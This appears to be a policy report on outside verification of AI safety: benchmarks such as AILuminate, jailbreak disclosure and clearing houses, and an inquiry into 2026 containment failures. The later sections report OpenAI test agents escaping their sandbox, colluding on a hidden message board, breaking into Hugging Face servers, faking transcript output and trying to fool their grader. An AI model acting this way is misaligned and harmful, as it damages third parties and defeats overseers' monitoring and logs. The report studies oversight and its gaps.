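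Other developers can ask MLCommons to test their systems, but they can try the practice prompts first and ask only if the result looks good. The main policies that Ghosh and colleagues list contain no procedure for contesting a grade, although MLCommons may update published results when problems arise. Kurt Bollacker, MLCommons' director of engineering, said in Dark Reading's *AI Consortium Plans Toolkit to Rate AI Model Safety* (2024) that "The goal here is not to call out unsafe models". A consortium that had to rule on a disputed fix could hardly avoid calling out unsafe models.

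MLCommons is stricter about how developers use a grade. They may not tune a system to refuse the topics in the test, and they must state which version of the benchmark they used. If they advertise a grade, the system on sale must have the same weights, safety features and standing instructions as the one MLCommons tested. A developer that breaks these rules risks a public correction, the loss of the right to use the benchmark's name, or a permanent ban, which would deter only developers that want a grade.

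### Keeping the test secret from members

A developer that trained its model on the official prompts could earn a high grade without making the model any safer. To prevent this, MLCommons bars its suppliers from selling the same prompts to anyone else and holds reserve prompts it can swap in. It also keeps the exact design of its judges secret, because a developer could otherwise install the judges as a filter and get a perfect score.

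The test's weak point is that its official prompts pass through the developer's systems whenever MLCommons tests a closed model such as Claude, which runs on computers its developer controls or rents. Ghosh and colleagues list this among the ways the benchmark could fail. One remedy they mention is to ask the developer's engineers to confirm that they will not record the prompts, but that requires trusting the company being tested. An outside auditor with access to the logs could check, but MLCommons, as an ordinary customer, has no such access.

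Keeping the official prompts secret also doesn't prevent developers from training their models for the test. MLCommons publishes a tenth of the practice prompts and supplies the rest on request. Because the practice and official prompts come from the same pool, training on the practice set would probably raise the official score too. Testing with new prompts from the same suppliers would expose a model that had memorised particular questions, but not one that had learned the suppliers' style.

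### Using a standing test for a new flaw

Under the rule about advertised systems, a fix that changes a safety feature automatically voids the system's grade. Anthropic made such a change when it put a new classifier on Fable 5, so any earlier AILuminate grade would no longer have applied. MLCommons could run the same prompts on the old and new versions to see what else had changed. Because the test is automated, it could do this quickly for every developer, without relying on the developer's own account. It might catch a fix that strengthened protection in one category but weakened it in another.

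The MLCommons test would be poor at showing whether the repair had worked. A new jailbreak is unlikely to be among the prompts MLCommons chose in advance. Even if ten of the 12,000 official prompts triggered the flaw, a complete repair would improve the score by less than 0.1 percentage points, well within the margin of error. Like FAR.AI's leaderboard, the test also contains no legitimate requests, so it can't be used to measure how many of them a fix wrongly blocks.

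The technique from the Amazon report would be especially hard for AILuminate to catch. AILuminate puts hacking in the same category as fraud, drug crimes and labour trafficking, so few of its prompts cover hacking. Under its guidelines, human raters should also treat a truly ambiguous exchange as benign. They would probably pass an answer to "fix this code", and a judge model trained on their labels would learn to do the same.

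AILuminate is no better suited to rating severity. Every violation counts the same in the overall score, so a chatbot loses as much for investment advice without a disclaimer as for instructions to make nerve gas. The category grades separate these two cases, but within a category a vague hint and a working recipe still count the same. The guidelines take some account of what is available elsewhere, since they generally let a chatbot repeat common knowledge, as a search engine would. But the judges decide only whether an answer breaks the standard, not how much more an attacker could do with it than with his other tools, which is the main question in the scales for single jailbreaks. Goel and colleagues say that their jailbreak grades are not "an assessment of risk", because an attacker needs to succeed only once.

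MLCommons has published many of these limits itself. Ghosh and colleagues add that the standard follows American cultural norms and that the public had no formal chance to comment on it. Independent criticism is harder to find. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) scores AILuminate and its predecessor on how easily they could mislead users, but the project grew out of a list of problems that MLCommons' benchmark team compiled.

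Jim McGregor, an analyst at Tirias Research, doubted in 2024 that MLCommons could keep up with the field, and told Dark Reading that trying was "like chasing after a car on your feet". The jailbreak benchmark's record partly supports his doubt, since its first results covered models from the summer of 2025 and the next version included no results. Volunteers who decide by consensus can maintain a standard over several years, but in June 2026 Anthropic and the government needed a verdict on one jailbreak within days.

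## Clearing houses for flaw reports, in software and in AI

A benchmark like the one from MLCommons can't deal with jailbreaks that outsiders discover later. Software companies have long handled flaws that outsiders find through clearing houses, which receive reports, pass them to every affected company, and coordinate repair and publication. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a clearing house for jailbreaks modelled on the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC). CERT/CC belongs to Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, a research organisation that the US government funds.

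### How CERT/CC handles a flaw

CERT/CC has taken reports of software flaws since 1988. Researchers normally tell the software's maker first and turn to CERT/CC when they need help or when a flaw affects many products. Staff check each report and can decline a valid one because the flaw is minor or they lack the time. If they accept, CERT/CC contacts the maker and sets an embargo, a period in which everyone who knows the details keeps them private. It also warns companies that build the flawed code into their own products. The maker and the researcher usually see a draft of the advisory, called a Vulnerability Note, a week or two before CERT/CC publishes it.

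The embargo normally lasts 45 days, and CERT/CC publishes when it ends even if no patch exists. The rule dates from October 2000 (Menke, 2000, *CERT will publicize all new security vulnerabilities within 45 days*). CERT/CC defends it in its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, arguing that researchers who see no prospect of responsible publication often release the details themselves to force a company to act. CERT/CC publishes sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, and later if the repair requires changes to a standard or to the core of an operating system. A company that disputes the assessment can have its statement included in the advisory, but CERT/CC decides when to publish.

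CERT/CC uses "validation" to mean checking that a report is accurate, not that a patch works. The table of roles in its *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* assigns the patch to the software's maker and confirmation of the fix to the person who reported the flaw. CERT/CC coordinates the companies involved and develops advice and workarounds. In its guide for reporters, it also promises to work with the maker "to develop and test patches if necessary". But its disclosure policy doesn't require a patch to pass any test before publication, so this help doesn't amount to certifying that patches work.

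Relying on the reporter to check a fix takes little effort, and the reporter knows the flaw well. But a reporter who only repeats her own attack will miss its variants. The incomplete 2016 repair to the Java library would have passed that check.

### More reports than analysts

CERT/CC and many software makers give each published vulnerability a number, called a CVE identifier. NIST's National Vulnerability Database lists all of these and adds details that help companies decide what to fix first, such as a severity score and a list of affected products. NIST used to try to add these details to every entry.

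NIST could not keep up with submissions to its National Vulnerability Database. NIST (2026) reports that submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and that a backlog began to build in early 2024. Its analysts completed nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but still didn't clear the backlog. Submissions in the first three months of 2026 were nearly a third higher than a year before. NIST's announcement doesn't include a count of the unfinished entries, but its computer scientist Harold Booth told a conference in April that the backlog "keeps increasing", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026).

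On 15 April 2026 NIST stopped trying to analyse every entry. It now adds details only to entries that meet its criteria for widespread impact, and lists the others as lowest priority. It moved backlogged entries from before March 2026 into a category called "Not Scheduled". None of these was on the government's list of vulnerabilities that attackers have already exploited, because NIST has always dealt with those first. Users can still email NIST to ask it to analyse a particular entry.

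NIST also stopped routinely scoring the severity of vulnerabilities that are submitted with a score. Many software makers can submit entries for their own products, so in those cases the maker's score now stands unless somebody asks NIST for another. NIST says this avoids duplicate work, and the two scores may well agree for most entries. But users have lost a routine second opinion because NIST had too few analysts, and an AI clearing house with too few staff could also end up accepting developers' ratings.

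Nobody knows how many reports a clearing house for AI flaws would get. FAR.AI's toolkit alone yielded hundreds of universal jailbreaks, so one team could send a small office more reports than it could handle, most of them variations on a few ideas. Each serious report might also need a chemist or a security expert to judge the model's output.

### What happens to a jailbreak report now

According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a concrete way to report jailbreaks in August 2026. A researcher with a jailbreak that yields help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons must first be accepted into a paid bounty programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic forbids participants to reveal jailbreaks without its consent, even after it has fixed them. OpenAI's agreement covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications.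 CERT/CC's rules, by contrast, let researchers keep ownership of the information they report and publish it at any time.

These agreements also make it unclear whether a researcher who finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models may tell the other companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that some secrecy is necessary, because criminals could use a published jailbreak before the developer blocks it. They object to the agreements continuing after the fix, when secrecy mainly protects the developer's reputation.

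Anthropic handles cyber jailbreaks differently from weapons jailbreaks. After the Fable 5 dispute, it opened a programme that pays nothing but accepts reports from anyone and requires no non-disclosure agreement. Researchers can publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and they are free to warn other developers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure explains the difference, since weapons jailbreaks are no less dangerous. The timing makes that plausible, but another reason may be that defenders can learn from a published hacking technique, whereas few people outside the AI companies could use details of a weapons jailbreak to protect anyone.

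Other developers either have no disclosure programme or exclude jailbreaks from it. xAI, now SpaceXAI, directs reports about its models to an email address. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed the company a report of a universal jailbreak with screenshots, including redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. This is his account of a single report, and xAI may have acted on it without telling him. But he had no way to find out, and there was no neutral body he could turn to next.

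Google says it excludes jailbreaks because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", and it prefers the reporting tools built into its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried those tools. A thumbs-down button lets the user label an answer as unsafe, but Google doesn't acknowledge the report. A form for unlawful content comes with a warning that Google may take no action. Neither has room to describe the jailbreak method, so Google would learn about one bad answer but not how to produce hundreds more.

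They also dispute the reason itself, because some techniques let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. UK AISI's work partly supports both sides, since it led Anthropic to address one whole class of weakness, but UK AISI also kept finding new jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 Sol. Even if Google is right about how long repairs take, that is a poor reason not to accept a report, since CERT/CC handles slow repairs by extending the embargo.

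Developers may also have a legal motive for leaving reports unanswered. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest this only as a possible explanation, citing legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a company's record of its model's risks could later help people who sue it for negligence. If the explanation is correct, a clearing house would weaken the motive, because a dated record would exist whether or not the developer replied, but that record would also give developers a reason not to join.

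### The proposal of August 2026

Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask developers to start with changes they can make on their own. Non-disclosure agreements should cover harmful outputs and full prompts, but let researchers describe their work in general terms once the flaw is fixed or a set period has passed. Researchers should also be free to inform governments and other affected developers. Developers should publish their severity criteria and accept reports all year. If they grade reports themselves, an independent expert should be able to hear appeals. A developer could still overrule the expert, but only if its leadership signed the decision and its published statistics counted the overruling.

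In the medium term, they want a third-party organisation to take over much of this work:

- It would accept reports from users and researchers after checking who they are.
- Its staff would grade every report against one set of criteria, written with input from the leading developers, and outside specialists would check the most dangerous outputs.
- It would notify all affected developers and the relevant government agencies at the same time, set an embargo, and help developers share repairs, for example by hosting data for training classifiers.
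- After the embargo, it would help researchers publish with credit, pay them from a fund that developers finance, and publish how often jailbreaks occur, how severe they are and how long each model's developer takes to fix them.

Common grading would be a clear improvement on developers grading reports about their own products. The organisation's independence would still depend on details the proposal leaves open, such as who appoints its staff and whether a developer could withdraw its money after a harsh grade. Outside specialists would also need scrutiny. FAR.AI is an obvious candidate for the work, but Gleave's biography lists OpenAI among the developers whose models it tests before release.

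The proposal has a larger gap on validating fixes, because none of the organisation's functions includes testing them. The organisation would publish how long each developer takes to fix a jailbreak, but someone has to decide when the jailbreak is fixed. If the developer decides, it can declare the jailbreak fixed after a narrow patch that blocks little beyond the reported prompt.

A clearing house would be well placed to fill this gap. Different people would send it versions of the same attack, so it would have a collection of variants that no single researcher has. It could share some with developers for training classifiers and keep the rest, so that it could test the classifiers on variants that weren't used in training.

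### What exists so far

Longpre and 33 co-authors set out an earlier design in 2025. As Longpre and Appel summarise it, a Disclosure Coordination Center would receive standard flaw reports and pass them along the whole supply chain, from training data suppliers to companies that build apps on a model. It would also decide how long to delay publication of sensitive flaws and consider requests for more time. Longpre and the co-authors also ask developers for a safe harbour, a promise not to sue researchers who follow the rules. Without this promise, testing for harmful answers can break a developer's terms of use.

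Part of the same team then built FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting tool. To design it, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (*FLARE-AI*, 2026) compared 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Only three of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports. The number of required fields ranged from 4 to 20, and most forms had a field for the model's name but not for its exact version or the product in which the reporter had used it. Developers said they needed both details to repair a flaw.

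FLARE-AI requires six fields and shows further questions only where they apply. The reporter chooses who receives the report, and recipients can include developers, CERT/CC and public databases of AI incidents. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) note in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations could otherwise take a day or more of filling in forms.

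Reports sent to CERT/CC enter VINCE, its case-management platform. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that experts from CERT/CC and a sister team for AI incidents review each report and arrange disclosure with affected companies if they think it necessary. They can then issue a CVE identifier and an advisory, as they do for software. When it was released on 1 July 2026, however, FLARE-AI was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations.

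Developers can also exchange information privately under an agreement that the Frontier Model Forum brokered among its members. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want members to use it to share jailbreak data and repair methods, and to publish how much they use it. Without such figures, outsiders can't tell whether a member that learns of a jailbreak tells the others. The agreement doesn't directly help independent researchers, who still have to find a developer that will accept their reports.

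The executive order of 2 June 2026 created a clearing house called Gold Eagle, which looks like the best-funded effort on paper. But it deals with vulnerabilities in ordinary software, including the many that AI models now find, and the launch statement from the White House (2026) doesn't mention jailbreaks. According to National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), the order gave the Treasury 30 days to form it with other agencies, and companies take part voluntarily. The administration launched it on 14 July. A White House official quoted in Gold's *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (2026) said engineers from industry and government would rank and fix the flaws together, but the White House would not name the companies involved.

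| Effort | State in 2026 | What it has handled |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure Coordination Center | A design from 2025, which FLARE-AI puts partly into practice | Nothing under that name |
| FLARE-AI | Demonstration since July | No count in its launch post |
| Forum's information-sharing agreement | In force among member companies | No usage figures that Barton-Cooper and Gleave could cite |
| Gold Eagle | Running since July, for software only | Intake has begun, according to the White House, which gave no numbers |

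Gold Eagle and FLARE-AI both send cases to CERT/CC. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (2026) says that Gold Eagle checks incoming reports, removes duplicates and opens cases for those that qualify in VINCE, CERT/CC's coordination platform. In Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026), Katie Moussouris warned that CERT/CC didn't have the money for enough analysts for a programme of this size. Reports could then wait for weeks or months. Jailbreak reports from FLARE-AI would compete for the same analysts.

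Experts disagreed about whether the government should be involved. Alex Stamos thought the private sector was already doing the job well, and that the government should rebuild CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency to which Congress had assigned this role. Moussouris saw value in a clearing house that checks reports and sends fixes to everyone affected, but doubted that the Treasury had earned researchers' trust. She also wanted it to record a baseline, because otherwise nobody could tell whether it had helped.

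Companies that share information about flaws with competitors may also need legal cover. A 2015 US law protects them from some antitrust and liability claims when they share information about cyber threats. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* warned that the law would expire on 30 September 2026 unless Congress renewed it, and advised companies unsure of its coverage to ask their lawyers. It is even less clear whether the law would cover a jailbreak that yields instructions for a chemical weapon, since that may not count as a cyber threat.

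### How far jailbreaks resemble software flaws

The comparison works best for flaws that many products share. When a vulnerability is in shared code, CERT/CC tells every company that uses it. A jailbreak can likewise work on several developers' models, and the developer that hears about it first has little reason to warn its competitors. A clearing house could test each reported jailbreak on all the leading models through ordinary customer accounts, if the developers' terms allowed it. It could then score the flaws together, so that no company could get its own flaw rated low by pointing to the same flaw in other companies' models.

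An embargo is harder to keep when more people receive the report. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) describes two software embargoes that failed in one week of October 2026. In one case, details of a flaw appeared on a public forum a day early. According to the security company Akamai, a researcher then published a reconstruction before a patch existed, and attackers began trying it before most administrators knew of the danger. The labels researchers use to mark who may see a report have no legal force. AI tools have also shortened the time between a leak and a working attack to hours. A jailbreak would often be even quicker to exploit, because it may be a prompt that anyone can paste.

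The 45-day rule also fits jailbreaks less well than software flaws. A software advisory helps customers even without a patch, because they can switch off the affected feature or watch for attacks. People who use a chatbot can do little about its safeguards, and the people most at risk from a weapons jailbreak may not use it at all. If the developer has only a partial fix on day 45, publishing the method could help attackers more than anyone else. The problem is worse for open-weight models, because the developer can't repair copies already downloaded.

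In reply, Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose keeping full prompts and dangerous outputs secret, while researchers describe their work in general terms and the clearing house publishes figures for each model. This seems workable, because buyers and governments need to know that a model had a serious flaw and how long it lasted, but not the words that triggered it. However, it puts less pressure on companies than CERT/CC's deadline does, since a developer will probably worry less about a delay reported as one number in an annual table than about the publication of a working attack.

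A clearing house would also collect dangerous material in one place. Moussouris made this objection to Gold Eagle's use of VINCE, calling a central store of unpatched vulnerabilities "a juicy target for adversaries". Anyone who broke into a jailbreak clearing house might get working methods for several leading models. Some of these methods would stay useful for longer than a patched software flaw because of incomplete repairs.

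The proponents have partial answers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose identity checks for people who submit jailbreaks and secure hosting for shared data. FLARE-AI lets a reporter create and download a report without the system storing or sending it, and directs people who find child sexual abuse material to the authorities instead of accepting the files. Keeping reports out of a central store also has risks, because researchers with no safe channel may post jailbreaks on social media or sell them. A clearing house could reduce what a thief would gain by encrypting each report for its recipients and keeping only a summary. But then it couldn't retest the jailbreak after the developer's next update and would lose the variants it needs to check a fix.

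## Outside investigators after the 2026 containment failures

Clearing houses depend on someone noticing a flaw and reporting it. In July 2026, a flaw became apparent when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then let three outside researchers into its offices to study what the agents had done. The researchers explained much of the agents' behaviour, but their agreement with OpenAI excluded its fixes from the study.

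### How the agents got out

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a given software vulnerability and retrieve a hidden string, the "flag", as proof. The agents worked in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, with no direct internet connection. They could install software through Artifactory, a package service on OpenAI's network that was connected to the internet. On 8 July, agents made Artifactory fetch outside web pages. They also began leaving each other messages in Artifactory's folder names.

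According to OpenAI's technical report, an agent found 14 Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset on 10 July and posted them on the message board. Over the next three days, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask about its own data. It did not discover until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

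There had been earlier warnings. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board. On 27 June, responders traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym run that was using Artifactory in the same way, and on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the message board's significance at the time.

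### Six days inside OpenAI

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on 26 August, the same day OpenAI published its own findings. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI. Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, another safety organisation, and took part under a contract with METR.

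The investigators had planned to spend two days on OpenAI's premises but spent six, over three visits. OpenAI gave them about 80 transcripts on the first visit and about 200 more later, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. OpenAI had picked the transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out what was missing, the investigators took random messages from the board and looked in the transcripts for the agents that had written them. They could trace only 3 of 15 messages about the attack. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

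OpenAI then provided a much larger set, bringing the total to about 1,300. This time the investigators found the exact action behind 93 of 100 randomly sampled messages, and probably the right agent for six more. They learned only from the larger set that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. OpenAI's first selection could have misled them even if the company hid nothing. A consortium could require the same sampling check in every inquiry, because it shows how much is missing even when the developer chooses the data.

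| | What the investigators had | What they lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | About 1,300, with the agents' raw reasoning | Small parts of most transcripts, often because a container had reset |
| Messages | Over 70,000 messages and files from the main board | Some messages that agents exchanged elsewhere |
| Models | GPT-5.6 Sol, with its cyber classifiers switched off | The internal research model behind about 95% of the agents |
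| Systems | Data that OpenAI extracted for them, partly at their request | Direct access to data on OpenAI's infrastructure |

They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the internal model after the attack, and said its own researchers couldn't use it either. This was a sensible precaution, but it meant no outsider could rerun the model to see whether it would behave the same way.

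Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models read), so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on that model. Wijk and colleagues found that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent had submitted malicious code under an innocent description. They didn't catch it lying, but doubt they would have noticed if it had. A consortium could use a competitor's model instead, but OpenAI would be unlikely to want its transcripts sent to a competitor. An open-weight model running on OpenAI's premises might avoid both problems if it was capable enough.

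### What OpenAI could exclude or remove

OpenAI set the dates the inquiry would cover, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. One, which OpenAI requested, was whether the benchmark had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The agreement left out how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. It also left out how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the breach went, and whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs were adequate. The decision of 27 June not to stop the run fell within the dates, but none of the seven questions covered it.

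OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of the inquiry's scope and terms. The investigators' private version quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times. OpenAI allowed 30 direct quotations in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. They state at the top of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. Without that statement, readers would have to guess how much the cuts matter.

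OpenAI influenced more than the cuts. The investigators also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone after its feedback. They write in a footnote that they knew a report could discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected some of their judgement calls. They stand by their substantive conclusions. Any investigator who needs the developer's permission to come back will feel the same pressure.

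A commenter on the forum LessWrong, responding to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, blamed OpenAI for imposing these terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to control the text and to have the kind of access the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates transport accidents in the United States. METR had obtained somewhat clearer terms for an earlier study of four developers. According to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control.

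### Where the two accounts differ

Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them took part in the attack. OpenAI's technical report describes the individual break-ins in more detail, but its narrative refers to "agents" without giving a total. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) notes that some agents refused to join. However, the outside investigators found that of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% quickly joined in, though some may have done so only briefly. A few agents considered alerting a human, but none did.

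The accounts also differ on motive. OpenAI's technical report says the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". Wijk and colleagues found that, within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. But the agents believed the scorer, the program that would grade their work, would read their transcripts and fail them for getting the flag by the wrong route. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it.

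In a shorter post published the same day, OpenAI partly agrees. It still calls the search for solutions a primary driver, but adds that many agents kept attacking days after they had found the correct flag because of a check they believed the grader would make. OpenAI's grader never made that check. OpenAI traces the belief to the benchmark's paper and code, which some agents had read online. Wijk and colleagues add that the agents' instructions also claimed that any other route would count as a failure. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) noted that OpenAI's report left out the prompt. The outside investigators therefore supplied some of this missing information.

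The right repairs depend on why the agents acted as they did. If they had been acting only to get answers, protecting the answers better would have removed much of the incentive. But it would have done little to stop agents that already had the flags. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board. OpenAI plans to reward models for reporting a broken task or stopping safely, which fits the outsiders' explanation better than its original one.

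The most important disagreement may be about the transcripts. Agents developed a way to make a transcript show one command and its result while the computer ran a different command. Wijk and colleagues found false results in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All of these were obvious small tests, and the preparations were visible in the record. OpenAI says in its technical report that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with the false results unless OpenAI means only that no agent changed a log afterwards. The outside investigators didn't find any agent doing that either. The disagreement should be resolved because OpenAI's improved monitors also read the agents' recorded actions. The investigators couldn't resolve it because they hadn't seen OpenAI's report before publication and checking it was outside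 their remit.

### Who tested the repairs

OpenAI has restricted internet access for its research systems, moved risky work into stronger sandboxes and extended its automatic monitoring of agents' reasoning. If the monitor raises a very serious alarm, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

OpenAI offers two results in support of its safeguards, both from its own tests. It says its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI used lessons from the incident to improve how its monitors detect these behaviours. If the current monitor includes those improvements, it was tested on the incident it was tuned to detect, so the result is weak evidence that it would catch a different one.

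OpenAI also found that agents became over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when it added the instructions and software that its customers' versions use. OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary. They also provide little evidence about the setting where the incident happened, because OpenAI switches off some customer safeguards when it measures what a model can do.

Several outsiders took part in the response, but neither OpenAI's reports nor the METR and Redwood inquiry describes an outside test of the new sandboxes and monitors. CrowdStrike, a security company that OpenAI had hired partly to assist its lawyers, checked key findings and advised on changes. JFrog, which makes Artifactory, worked with OpenAI to reproduce the vulnerabilities and validate the patches. This was a real check on one part of the repair, but JFrog was checking fixes to its own software. The wider programme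 went through OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

Outside testers could put equally capable agents in the rebuilt environment, give them impossible tasks and a large budget, and place decoys where the real companies would be. They would count how many agents got out, how soon the monitors detected it, and how often the monitors stopped harmless research. METR has argued that a full inquiry should examine whether a developer's planned countermeasures address the root causes. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's estimate that an inquiry of this scope could take weeks or months. The team at OpenAI had six days on site and no mandate to assess the planned countermeasures.

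### Money and dependence

METR took no payment from OpenAI for the inquiry, in line with its usual policy, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models. The investigators value this access at about $400,000. Without it, they could not have read the transcripts in the time they had.

In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in the previous six months. That is a large sum for a non-profit and close to UK AISI's estimated yearly budget, but it is small relative to the work of checking a leading developer. The three investigators used about $67,000 worth of computing a day, and at that rate $71 million would last less than three years, without counting salaries. OpenAI said it had reviewed millions of agent runs for its own investigation, while the outside investigators saw about 1,300.

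METR refuses fees, so a developer can't pressure it by threatening to stop paying. But like UK AISI, it still depends on developers' willingness to cooperate. A consortium with its own money would depend on it too, unless a law or binding contract guaranteed it access.

### The dismissals of October 2026

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been METR's main technical contact at OpenAI during the inquiry, and Balesni says he also worked on the Hugging Face investigation.

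The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes Korbak as saying that OpenAI told him, only verbally and without details, that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believes the real reason was his warnings that developers are losing the ability to monitor what agents think. Balesni says OpenAI told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), he calls the grounds a pretext. Wang warned that staff who raise concerns or work closely with outsiders could now expect the same treatment.

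OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement of 9 October, its research leaders said an internal investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the three had described. They denied that anyone had lost a job for raising safety concerns, and said OpenAI was finalising contracts with outside assessors. Financial Express reprints the statement in *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, in the newsletter thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report in which people familiar with the matter said the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

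Neither side has published evidence that would settle the dispute. Both sides agree that contact with outsiders was part of it, but disagree about whether it broke the rules and whether it was the real reason. Korbak could have had permission to talk to METR and still have shared something he shouldn't have. OpenAI could also have enforced a vague rule against people it found troublesome.

Either way, the case can make other employees more careful about what they tell an investigator. The inquiry relied on OpenAI researchers to explain how the data had been put together, and outsiders cannot easily replace that help. A consortium would need a written agreement on which staff may talk to it, what they may share and through which channel, so that both sides could check the terms if the developer later accused an employee of saying too much. The agreement should also bar retaliation for disclosures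 it permits and require the developer to tell the consortium if it removes a contact person. These terms would matter even more for evaluators who work inside a company permanently.

### When the tester causes the harm

Verifiers can lose control of agents too, as UK AISI did when agents in its cyber tests acted against real systems on the internet. Wijk and colleagues, citing the institute's incident report, mention that other companies' agents have also improvised message boards. Another incident involved Irregular, a company that tests models for developers. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that OpenAI described the UK AISI and Irregular incidents as separate from the Hugging Face attack. If so, a faulty package service at OpenAI is not the only cause of escapes from cyber tests.

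A consortium would be especially exposed to this risk, because it would have to test models without safeguards and give them hard tasks and plenty of time. The agents that attacked Hugging Face worked under the same conditions. OpenAI found that agents that could use more reasoning were more likely to join the message board.

The July failures suggest what a consortium should have to do before it runs such tests:

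- It should treat every service the agents can reach as a possible way out, and keep separate runs from sharing one. Artifactory connected the agents both to the internet and to each other.
- It should look for impossible tasks beforehand and let agents report a task as broken without losing marks for it.
- Someone should watch the runs as they happen, with the authority to stop them without asking the people who want the results.
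- It should store its logs where the agents can't change them. OpenAI copied the message board a day after agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held it, so the investigators couldn't rule out tampering.
- It should tell affected outsiders as soon as it suspects a breach, and agree in advance who pays for the damage.

The consortium's own computers need protection from human attackers as well. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in the other they probed its public systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. A consortium would be a more valuable target than METR, as would a jailbreak clearing house.

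These duties cost money and slow the work of a consortium that already struggles to keep up with releases. The consortium could limit the cost by running the riskiest tests in a few shared, well-defended facilities, so that each member doesn't have to build its own. It could also run them on the developer's premises, but the developer would then control the equipment and the logs. If agents escape from one of the consortium's tests, the consortium should hand the investigation to a body that had no part in running that test, and give that body the right to examine the repairs and publish its findings.

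## Embedded evaluators and who pays them

The team from METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and studied only the questions that OpenAI agreed to. Embedded evaluators are outside assessors who would work inside a developer for much longer, with access close to an employee's. On 12 September 2026, in the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. Both companies named their first evaluators within ten weeks. Anthropic chose the consulting company Accenture, which it pays directly and which already helps other businesses adopt Anthropic's models. OpenAI chose four research organisations but gave them far less access than its employees have.

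### What Accenture will do at Anthropic

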